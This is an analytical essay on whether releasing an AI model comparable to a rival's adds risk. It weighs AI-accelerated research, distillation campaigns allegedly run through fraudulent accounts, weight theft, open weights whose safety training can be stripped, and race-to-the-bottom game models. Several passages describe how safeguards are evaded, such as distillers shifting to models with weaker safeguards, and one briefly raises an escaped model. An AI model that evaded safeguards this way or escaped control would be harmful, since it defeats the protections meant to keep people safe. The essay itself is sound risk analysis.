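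Karnofsky conceded that losing careful companies would slow progress slightly, because some talented people work on AI capabilities only out of concern for safety. He would prefer slower progress, other things being equal, but thinks losing those companies would do more harm. He also acknowledged a large conflict of interest, since he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder.

His argument is less convincing for a single release, which a company can withhold without leaving the field. Suppose a release lets a developer raise an extra $10 billion, of which $7 billion would otherwise have gone to rivals and $3 billion outside the AI industry. The release then moves $7 billion to a developer that may be more careful, and adds $3 billion to AI development. To show that the first effect outweighs the second, the developer would need to know where its investors would otherwise have put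 their money, and would need evidence that it spends the money more safely than those rivals would. Karnofsky calls the slowing "slight" but gives no figure, and even a small delay might matter more than the extra care.

### Customers who use the model to build AI

Some customers would use the new model to write software for training AI, design chips or run experiments. Rival developers may be among them, but they would benefit only to the extent that the new model is better than what they already have. If a rival's own model makes its engineers 50 percent more productive and the new one would make them 55 percent more productive, switching would raise their output by only about 3 percent (1.55/1.50). A developer without a good coding model could gain much more, but it could already buy a product of similar quality.

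Most of the striking figures about AI and software come from AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. Anthropic also reported that each engineer added roughly eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and neither measures research progress. Engineers may accept longer programs when a machine writes them, and Claude may have taken over the easiest work.

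Faster coding shortens only the coding part of a project. If coding takes 40 percent of a project's time and a model makes it four times as fast, coding then takes 10 percent of the original time and the other work still takes 60 percent. The project finishes in 70 percent of the original time, or about 1.4 times as fast.

Surveys outside the companies suggest smaller productivity gains than Anthropic's staff report. Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. Both estimates are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think the higher one is very likely too high. A 2025 study by Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive, but coding models have improved a great deal since.

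AI models have been less impressive on a real research problem. The Decoder describes a METR test based on a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models an advanced version of the program and up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. The models might have contributed more at an earlier stage, before people had found the easiest improvements.

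None of this evidence isolates the effect of releasing a model. A waiting-list experiment with AI research teams could isolate it if the teams kept their access to rivals' models.

### Whether faster AI research has become self-sustaining

If better models speed up research enough, AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and estimate how close AI development is to it. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given capability.

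Their rough calibration uses two relationships from past data. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so they assume that a given percentage increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by the same percentage. Doubling efficiency in turn adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index. The remaining unknown is how much each point helps researchers. If each point raised research effort by about 15 percent, 4.5 points would roughly double effort, which would double efficiency again. If each point helped more than that, growth would accelerate without outside help.

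Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent or less per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude now makes them four times as productive. If they are right, the gain is about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. The researchers conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

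The estimate is uncertain. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. Shortages of chips or data could slow progress early on, and AI may become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work.

Feedback below the threshold still makes development faster. With the figures above, a permanent 1 percent increase in research effort would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by about 1 percent without help from AI, but by a little over 2 percent with it. If a release brings in money that pays for more research, the feedback can roughly double that research's effect on algorithmic efficiency. The calibration leaves out the loop through revenue and investment, partly because Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower, so it is not evidence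 that the money from a release has little effect.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a different threshold: a doubling of the pace of progress, so that developers achieve in one year what would have taken two at the earlier rate. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grew threefold in a normal year, their combined growth would be ninefold, and a doubled pace would mean growth of about 81-fold. Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly have caused much of the increase.

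In August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic reported that the pace of progress had not doubled, but that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Its evidence was already thin in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgment about Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the company's models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work. Anthropic had argued that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job, but a model can speed up a team considerably without replacing anyone on it.

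A release could also cause harmful acceleration without bringing AI development closer to Anthropic's threshold. Even a 20 percent faster pace would fit a year's progress into ten months. The threshold concerns progress that AI automation has plausibly caused, so it is not designed to detect acceleration from a release whose revenue pays for more staff and chips.

### What a lost month costs

If a dangerous capability is coming anyway, the harm from it arriving earlier depends on what people would have done with the extra time. Anthropic's Risk Report mentions research on models that are advanced enough to be informative but less dangerous than their successors, practice with safety measures, and time for governments to regulate. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the company as writing that effectively slowing development to gain time "would likely be a good thing".

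Anthropic also gives reasons why faster development might reduce risk. If development slowed, democracies might lose their current lead over authoritarian states in AI, and developers might switch to training methods more likely to produce models with dangerous goals. These reasons depend on who slows down and what replaces today's methods, so they could apply to a long national pause but not to a short delay by one company.

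Speeding up AI development can cancel the benefit of moving customers from a riskier rival. As a toy example, suppose that moving them lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, while each month of lost preparation raises it by 0.1 points. A release that speeds up development by two months then leaves the risk unchanged, and one that speeds it up by three months raises the risk by 0.1 points.

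Past growth gives a rough estimate of how much more computing power a developer would need to gain two months. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so their combined effect has grown 12- to 15-fold a year. At that rate, two months of growth multiplies it by about 1.5 to 1.6. A release would therefore have to give the leading developer over 50 percent more training computing power than it would otherwise have had.

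| Risk removed by diversion (percentage points) | Acceleration that cancels it | Additional training computing power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 months | 51–57% |
| 0.1 | 1 month | 23–25% |
| 0.02 | 6 days | 4–5% |

The first row is reassuring, because income from one comparable model would rarely pay for such a large increase. But the benefit may be far smaller than 0.2 points. The people most likely to cause a catastrophe have little reason to switch to a safer model, and an escaped model may be able to cause one without any customers. If diversion removes only 0.02 points, six days of acceleration would cancel the benefit.

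The estimates of computing power are also rough, partly because public data on training runs since 2024 are scarce. If algorithmic efficiency is growing much faster than threefold a year, as some estimates suggest, a release would have to add more computing power to speed up development by the same amount of time. Feedback from AI-assisted research would reduce the computing power needed.

A month of acceleration also does more harm in some cases than in others. Suppose a law that protects people from a new capability takes effect in ten months. Moving the capability's arrival from month 11 to month 9 would expose people to it for a month without the law, but moving it from month 20 to month 18 would not, because the law would already be in force. A developer that estimates the harm from acceleration therefore has to know which defences are under way and when they will be ready.

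### Whether holding back stores up a later jump

A delay gains less time if development catches up afterwards. Anthropic's Risk Report raises this possibility, suggesting that advanced AI may be more dangerous if it arrives when hardware is very plentiful. If chips accumulate while developers hold back, the first company to resume could immediately train and run much more powerful models, with little warning for anyone else.

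Progress in algorithms could accumulate in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and computing power. With computing power of 4, a developer reaches a capability of 16 whether its algorithmic efficiency is 4 or 16. If computing power then rises to 16, capability rises to 64 in the first case and 256 in the second. In this model, improving algorithms while chips are scarce makes the later gain in capability sixteenfold instead of fourfold.

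They also give a reason to doubt that much progress would accumulate. Researchers have little incentive to look for algorithms that need more computing power than anyone has, so they may discover these algorithms only as the chips arrive.

The reply also applies poorly to withholding a single release. The developer can keep training new models, so its chips don't stand idle, and if the delay reduces the industry's income, companies will buy fewer chips. But a gap may grow between the models that companies use internally and those that the public knows. If a developer skipped two releases and sold the third, its customers would face three generations of changes at once. Giving outside researchers limited access or publishing test results might narrow that gap without a general release.

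A developer that makes this reply would need to show that chip production and research continue at nearly their normal pace during a delay, and that capabilities later return to their previous trend. If delaying a model's release by two months also delayed the next dangerous capability by two months, progress did not catch up afterwards. If the capability arrived only two weeks late, progress made up most of the delay, but the developer would still have to show that the faster progress did more harm than the remaining two-week delay did good.

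## How a release spreads capability to other developers and groups

A release can bring a dangerous capability sooner, and it can also give more developers, states and groups a capable model of their own. This second effect, diffusion, differs from growth in ordinary users. A company that hosts its model on its own servers and sells access can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. But if a customer uses that access to build a comparable model, the customer decides who may use the new model and which safeguards it has.

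The break-even rule for use does not count this harm. Suppose all 10 million users of a new model would otherwise have used a rival's riskier model, so the diversion share is 100 percent. One of those users is a company that trains its own unprotected model on the new model's answers. Without the release, it would have copied the rival's model. The release still adds to the risk if the new model's answers make the copy more capable.

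### Four ways capability spreads

A release can spread capability through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors from distilling them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she explained that a competitor can use distillation to speed up or skip some phases of development, but cannot copy a whole model that way.

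A thief who steals a model's weights gets the whole model without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, so stealing it is difficult but possible.

Methods also spread through research papers, leaks and employees who change jobs. A valuable idea may fit into a single sentence. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company develops its technology. Releases account for only some of this spread, because a company can sell a model without publishing its methods, and its employees can leave whether or not it sells anything.

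Finally, a successful model shows that something is achievable, which makes it less risky for others to attempt it. A comparable model usually shows little, because the rival's model already exists, but it can show that the same result costs less than people thought. When DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to the leading models in early 2025 with less computing power, it challenged the common belief that better models needed ever more of it, as Liu recalled in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). American agencies now object that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million leaves out data it obtained through distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

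### The accusations of large-scale distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, it had accused seven (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The table shows Anthropic's figures alongside the companies that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named in a joint advisory on September 8.

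| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic in February | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic in September | Named by the US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Yes |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Yes |
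| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days | No |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No total | No |
| StepFun | Not accused | Not accused | Yes |

The totals cover different periods, so they cannot be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's.

In a February memo to a House of Representatives committee, OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American companies' work. In July, OpenAI's president thought it was too early to say whether Moonshot had trained its latest model, Kimi K3, on OpenAI's outputs. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

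The Next Web reports that none of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment, and that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce had earlier given a fuller reply in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed out how soon Chinese models follow American ones, presumably to suggest that there is little time for copying. This argument is weak if developers distil continuously. Anthropic claims that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

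The advisory is the closest thing to independent confirmation, and it names five of the companies on Anthropic's list. It isn't fully independent, since the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own records and their government is competing with China over AI. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying that the government directed them.

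People disagree more about how much distillation matters than about whether it happens. The agencies call it the core of how these companies build models. Toner found strong evidence in April that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She warned against assuming that their progress rests only on theft. The number of exchanges can't settle this, because it measures how much text a company collected and not how much its model improved. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate of distillation's effect, since it has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that these limits look ineffective only because distillation has made up for them.

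### What a second comparable model adds

If a developer can already copy a rival's model, access to a second model of equal quality may add little. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. Those companies apparently already had enough answers, so more of the same kind should be of limited use to them.

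The second model is more useful if its strengths differ from the first's. Anthropic alleges that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai collected another American company's solutions to cybersecurity problems and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. If this is right, Z.ai used models from two competing companies for complementary tasks.

A second model also gives a distiller another target if the first developer blocks it. Suppose each developer has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping a campaign. With one model available, the campaign succeeds 20 percent of the time. With two, it succeeds against at least one of them 36 percent of the time. If the new developer stops 95 percent of campaigns, the figure is 24 percent. Good protection keeps the increase small, but it can't bring the total below 20 percent, because the rival's model remains available. Developers that warn each other about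 suspicious accounts could do better than this calculation suggests, and Anthropic has shared such information with other companies.

Z.ai's alleged behaviour fits this pattern. According to Anthropic, Z.ai staff first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5 but gave up because of the model's safeguards. They then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. On this account, Fable's release added little to the cybersecurity skills Z.ai could copy, which supports the modest claim that a well-protected release adds little risk. But the release did not reduce the copying, and Anthropic itself still sold Opus 4.6, one of the easier targets.

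Lower prices also help distillers, though perhaps not the largest companies. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per exchange, 20 million exchanges cost $2 million. If a competitor charged half as much, the distiller would save $1 million. That would matter little to Alibaba, but a small group might be able to afford a project it had ruled out. Distillers that use stolen payment cards, as Anthropic alleges some do, care less about the price.

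A developer's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from its own. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either subject, because it acquires general reasoning ability. If that holds up, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens will stop an amateur from getting an answer but not a competitor from building a model that could give one. Against this kind of spread, the better safeguards that make a developer's release look safer than its rival's matter only to the extent that they make the model harder to distil.

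### Another set of weights to steal

A second developer's model also gives thieves another target. If each model's weights have an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96 percent.

The release accounts for only part of the increase from 2 to 3.96 percent, because a thief can also steal an unreleased model. Suppose the new model's chance of theft is 1.5 percent if kept in-house and 2 percent if sold, since serving customers puts copies of the weights in more data centres and within reach of more staff. The chance of at least one theft is then 3.47 percent without the release and 3.96 percent with it, so the release adds about half a percentage point, a quarter of the total increase.

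Independence is also a doubtful assumption. A state that wants to steal one frontier model and doesn't care which will try the easier target, so a second model with much better security might add almost nothing to the risk of theft. If the second model has weaker security, it could make a theft much more likely.

None of the thefts that Toner described to the Senate involved a frontier model's weights. Besides the OpenAI breach, a Google employee took confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips, and hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. These cases show that AI companies have failed to protect valuable secrets, but we can't judge from them whether 2 percent a year is too high or too low for weights.

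A stolen model also loses its special value once anyone can download an equivalent.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for two Chinese models on cybersecurity tasks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap seems to have narrowed, though the estimates may not be strictly comparable. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, but this compares countries, not open and closed models.

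Some developers claim to be even closer. In July 2026, Moonshot presented Kimi K3 as competitive with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released the month before. Fortune (2026) described Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight model ever released. The comparison with Claude Fable 5 is Moonshot's own, though, and a model can match another on tests without matching it in long or unusual work. In a memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios called distillation a fragile foundation and expected it to become less dependable as companies get better at detecting it.

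A short lag before an open equivalent arrives supports the release claim, because everyone will soon have the capability anyway. If the lag is four months, a hosted model can add to misuse for only about that long, because the open model will then be a better option for people who want to avoid safeguards.

The lag may be short partly because leading models are released. Suppose open-weight developers would take seven months to catch up on their own but take four when they can distil the leading models. A company that cites the four-month lag as proof that the capability is coming regardless overlooks that models like its own shortened the lag by three months.

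Releasing a comparable model adds only the spread of capability that would not have happened without it. Suppose a rival's model goes on sale in January and the new model in March, and that without the new model an open equivalent would arrive in May. If distillers gain nothing from the new model that they couldn't get from the rival's, the open model still arrives in May and the release has not spread the capability. If the new model gives them something the rival's didn't and the open model arrives in April, the release has let anyone run the capability without safeguards a month earlier.

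Ideally, researchers would compare capabilities that developers sold to everyone with capabilities that they restricted. If open models took much longer to match the restricted ones, that would suggest general releases help them catch up. Claude Mythos Preview, restricted since April, is close to such a test. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil the model. By the end of September, as Ruberry notes, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in cybersecurity. If the warning is accurate, restriction did not extend Mythos's lead much beyond the usual few months. But Z.ai had allegedly been distilling cybersecurity skills from another company's top model at the time, so we can't tell whether it would have caught up without a publicly available model to copy.

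That allegation also shows how a comparable release could weaken another company's restriction. If one company limits access to a dangerous capability and a second sells a similar one to the public, distillers can learn from the second company's model. The release claim holds here only if the comparable model is already available to distillers, not just to approved customers.

### Hosted, restricted and open release

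How much a release can spread depends largely on how the developer makes the model available.

| | Hosted for the public | Restricted to approved customers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone who gets an account | People and firms the developer has vetted | Anyone with the hardware, or with access to a copy someone else runs |
| Distillation | The developer can look for it and block it | There are fewer accounts to watch | Nobody can prevent it |
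| Theft of weights | Possible | Possible | Unnecessary |
| Safeguards | The developer can improve them at any time | The developer can improve them at any time | Users can remove them |
| Withdrawal | Ends new use, but not copies already made | Ends new use, but not copies already made | Impossible |

A developer that hosts its model has less control than the table implies if it doesn't know who its customers are. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic believes one of those customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance records of a single person. Moonshot also allegedly saved some of the exchanges as training data, so the same traffic spread both access to Claude and the ability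 to imitate it.

Restricted access makes such resale harder, though it does little to prevent theft. It also reduces the developer's income and keeps the model from many people who would use it well.

A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses control of the model. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) that a small amount of further training can undo a model's safety training, and that even users with harmless purposes can weaken it by accident. Most amateurs could not modify the largest models themselves, but a capable team needs to remove the safeguards only once and can then share the result. Licences offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes that the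 licence prohibited.

The claim that a release replaces riskier use is therefore weakest here. It depends on the new model having better safeguards than the one it replaces, and for open weights that may be true only until someone modifies them. It also rests on a comparison of risk just before and just after the release, although the conditions that justified the release may change. A rival could later tighten its filters or withdraw its model, and the developer could not then recall the open one.

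The best reply, from Tse and colleagues, is that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Z.ai publishes open-weight models and is among the companies accused of distillation, so it benefits from this argument, but the argument is sound if "accessible" means accessible on the same terms. In an earlier example, a rival's hosted model helped 50 of 100 people who wanted to commit a serious crime. If a developer publishes an equally capable open model and 80 of the 100 can run a version without safeguards, all 80 get help, as do half of the other 20. The total rises from 50 to 90, even though the open model is no more capable than the hosted one.

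If an equally capable open model already existed, those 90 people could already have had its help, and a second one would add almost nothing unless it had different strengths or ran on cheaper hardware. A developer of open weights should therefore compare its model with what people can already do with other open models once the safeguards are removed. Tse and colleagues recommend testing for the most dangerous capabilities a skilled team could get out of the weights, and they set a lower threshold for calling a capability dangerous in an open model than in a hosted one. They concede that most current evaluations do not systematically compare a new model with what already exists.

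A developer can reduce guesswork by releasing a model in stages. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access to the hosted model, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The early stages give defenders time to prepare and let the developer stop if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, even if it misjudged how the model compares with existing ones.

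## How rivals respond to a release

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that rivals change only their prices. But a company that loses customers to a new model may try to win them back by releasing its own next model sooner, testing it less, or loosening its filters. It may also copy the new model's better safeguards.

A small reaction by rivals can outweigh the benefit of substitution, because rivals usually keep far more use than they lose. In an earlier invented example, a release prevented 120 harmful events by drawing 80 million sessions from rivals. Suppose those rivals still serve 400 million sessions. If they respond by testing less and their rate of harm rises from 4 to 4.3 events per million sessions, they cause 120 more events, which cancels the benefit. If they instead copy the released model's better filters and their rate falls to 3.7, the benefit doubles to 240 events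 prevented.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition could make AI developers careless. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down.

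Once a team wins, only its precautions matter. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss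 balance when

s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e·n), or zero if µ is at least e·n. If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

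The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. When µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

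Ignorance of capabilities is safest in all four rows of the table. When every team's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a team that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, while a team that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1 and has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A developer deciding whether to sell a finished model is already in the race, so releasing it does not add a competitor. But the leading company learns from the release that a rival has caught up, and if it had believed itself well ahead, it may then take less care.

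The percentages are not forecasts. The teams in the model make one choice in one race, whereas real companies release many models and can learn from accidents. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, points out that a disaster gives every team a payoff of zero, as if it harmed them all equally. After a smaller accident, the company responsible would probably lose more customers and face more lawsuits than its rivals, which would give it another reason to be careful.

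### When companies would slow down together

A later model, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), reverses the conclusion about information. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is doing the same.

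Knowing more about a rival can encourage a company to cut corners in a single race but help both companies hold back in a long one. A release gives rivals only some of this information, since it shows what a developer is willing to sell but not what it is training or using internally.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game that illustrates the companies' incentives. Each of two developers is either always safe or always unsafe. If both are safe, each earns 59 points on average. If only one is safe, it earns 5.4 and the unsafe one earns 121.6. If both are unsafe, each earns 68. But an unsafe developer may lose everything in a disaster, so its expected earnings depend on how likely a disaster is.

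| Chance that an unsafe developer loses everything | Expected points if unsafe against a safe rival | Expected points if both are unsafe | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | Both race, and both prefer this to mutual restraint |
| 30% | 85.1 | 47.6 | Both race, although both would gain from mutual restraint |
| 70% | 36.5 | 20.4 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
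| 95% | 6.1 | 3.4 | Both are safe |

At 30 percent, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had been safe. Between about 51.5 and 92.1 percent, they have a problem of trust, because each does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is being safe or racing.

Two developers in the same situation can also disagree about which row applies to them. If one believes the chance of disaster is 70 percent and the other believes it is 10 percent, the second will race even if the first offers to stop.

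The experiment's main result, given in its title, is that falling behind drives unsafe choices. If the same is true of companies, a release that takes the lead should push rivals toward unsafe choices more than one that only catches up. This slightly favours the release claim, because a comparable model doesn't put the leading company behind. It may still put weaker companies further behind in sales.

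### How better safeguards can lead to more dangerous models

A company that copies better safeguards may use them to release new models faster instead of making its existing products safer. Economists call this risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset new safety features in cars by driving more dangerously.

The effect can be large enough to make things worse. Suppose a developer has 10 units of value to lose in a disaster and gains one more for each unit of capability, C, that it puts on sale. The chance of disaster is C/S, where S measures the quality of its safety technology. The developer chooses C to maximise its expected value:

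(10 + C) × (1 − C/S)

The developer's best choice of capability is C = (S − 10)/2, where S is the level of safety technology. At S = 10, the developer sells nothing and there is no risk. At S = 20, it sells a model with a capability of 5 and accepts a 25 percent chance of disaster. At S = 40, it chooses a capability of 15, and the chance rises to 37.5 percent. Better safety technology increases the danger in this example because it makes a more capable model worth the risk to the developer.

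Risk compensation happens only if the developer can use the safety improvement to sell something more capable. If capability stayed at 5 while safety (S) rose from 20 to 40, the chance of disaster would fall from 25 to 12.5 percent. Under the release claim, the new model's dangerous capabilities are limited to the level of a rival's existing model, so risk compensation matters mainly for what companies do next. A rival that copies the safeguards might feel able to sell a model it had been holding back.

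Anthropic may be an example. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company has postponed the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. Better filters will then lead directly to the sale of more capable models. The risk may be lower than if Anthropic had sold them with the old filters, but it could be higher than if it had never sold them.

Cheaper computing power can have a similar effect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models companies that divide their resources between safety and performance. In the model, making computing power more expensive increases safety if added resources improve performance faster than safety, and reduces it if they improve safety faster. A subsidy that lets companies put more resources into both could therefore leave the public less safe.

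### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. His November essay describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, attracts talented staff through responsible practices, and gives the public information to help hold the industry to account. He adds that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

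His main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is Amodei's account, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. thezvi suspects some candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. The mechanism also depends on a company's reputation as an employer, so it is not evidence that selling another comparable model changes what rivals do.

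A release would improve rivals' safeguards only if customers preferred the safer product for its safety or rivals learned from it that strong safeguards are affordable. Karnofsky considers cost decisive. In his interview with Wiblin, he compared AI companies to the food companies that promised to sell only eggs from cage-free hens after a few protests. Those campaigns worked because the change was cheap for the companies and still helped the animals. He estimated that the companies kept about 50 percent or more of their promises.

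If he is right, a release could help spread an inexpensive filter or a better testing method, but would do much less to persuade a rival to give up months of sales. Amodei also acknowledges that leading companies have more influence but also speed up the whole field. A company with a comparable model would have less influence over its rivals, but it might also put less pressure on them to speed up.

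### Why safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a practice that moved from one company to others. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, though no law required them to. By the end of 2025, at least twelve companies had them.

Advocates and governments also encouraged companies to adopt safety frameworks. METR had helped develop the idea and promoted it. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Companies may have responded to the same advocates and governments without worrying about losing staff or customers to Anthropic. California and New York later passed laws that require large developers to have frameworks,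 so newer frameworks are even weaker evidence of voluntary imitation.

The frameworks also spread more easily than strict limits did, since Stelling and colleagues found that even companies with a framework did poorly at defining how much risk they would tolerate. A rival can publish a framework without delaying any model, so publishing one is weak evidence that it would accept a burdensome safeguard.

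To find evidence that competition spreads safer practices, researchers could check whether the companies that lost the most job candidates or customers to a safer rival were the first to copy its practices, and whether they did so before any government asked them to.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 produced evidence for both kinds of race. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use.

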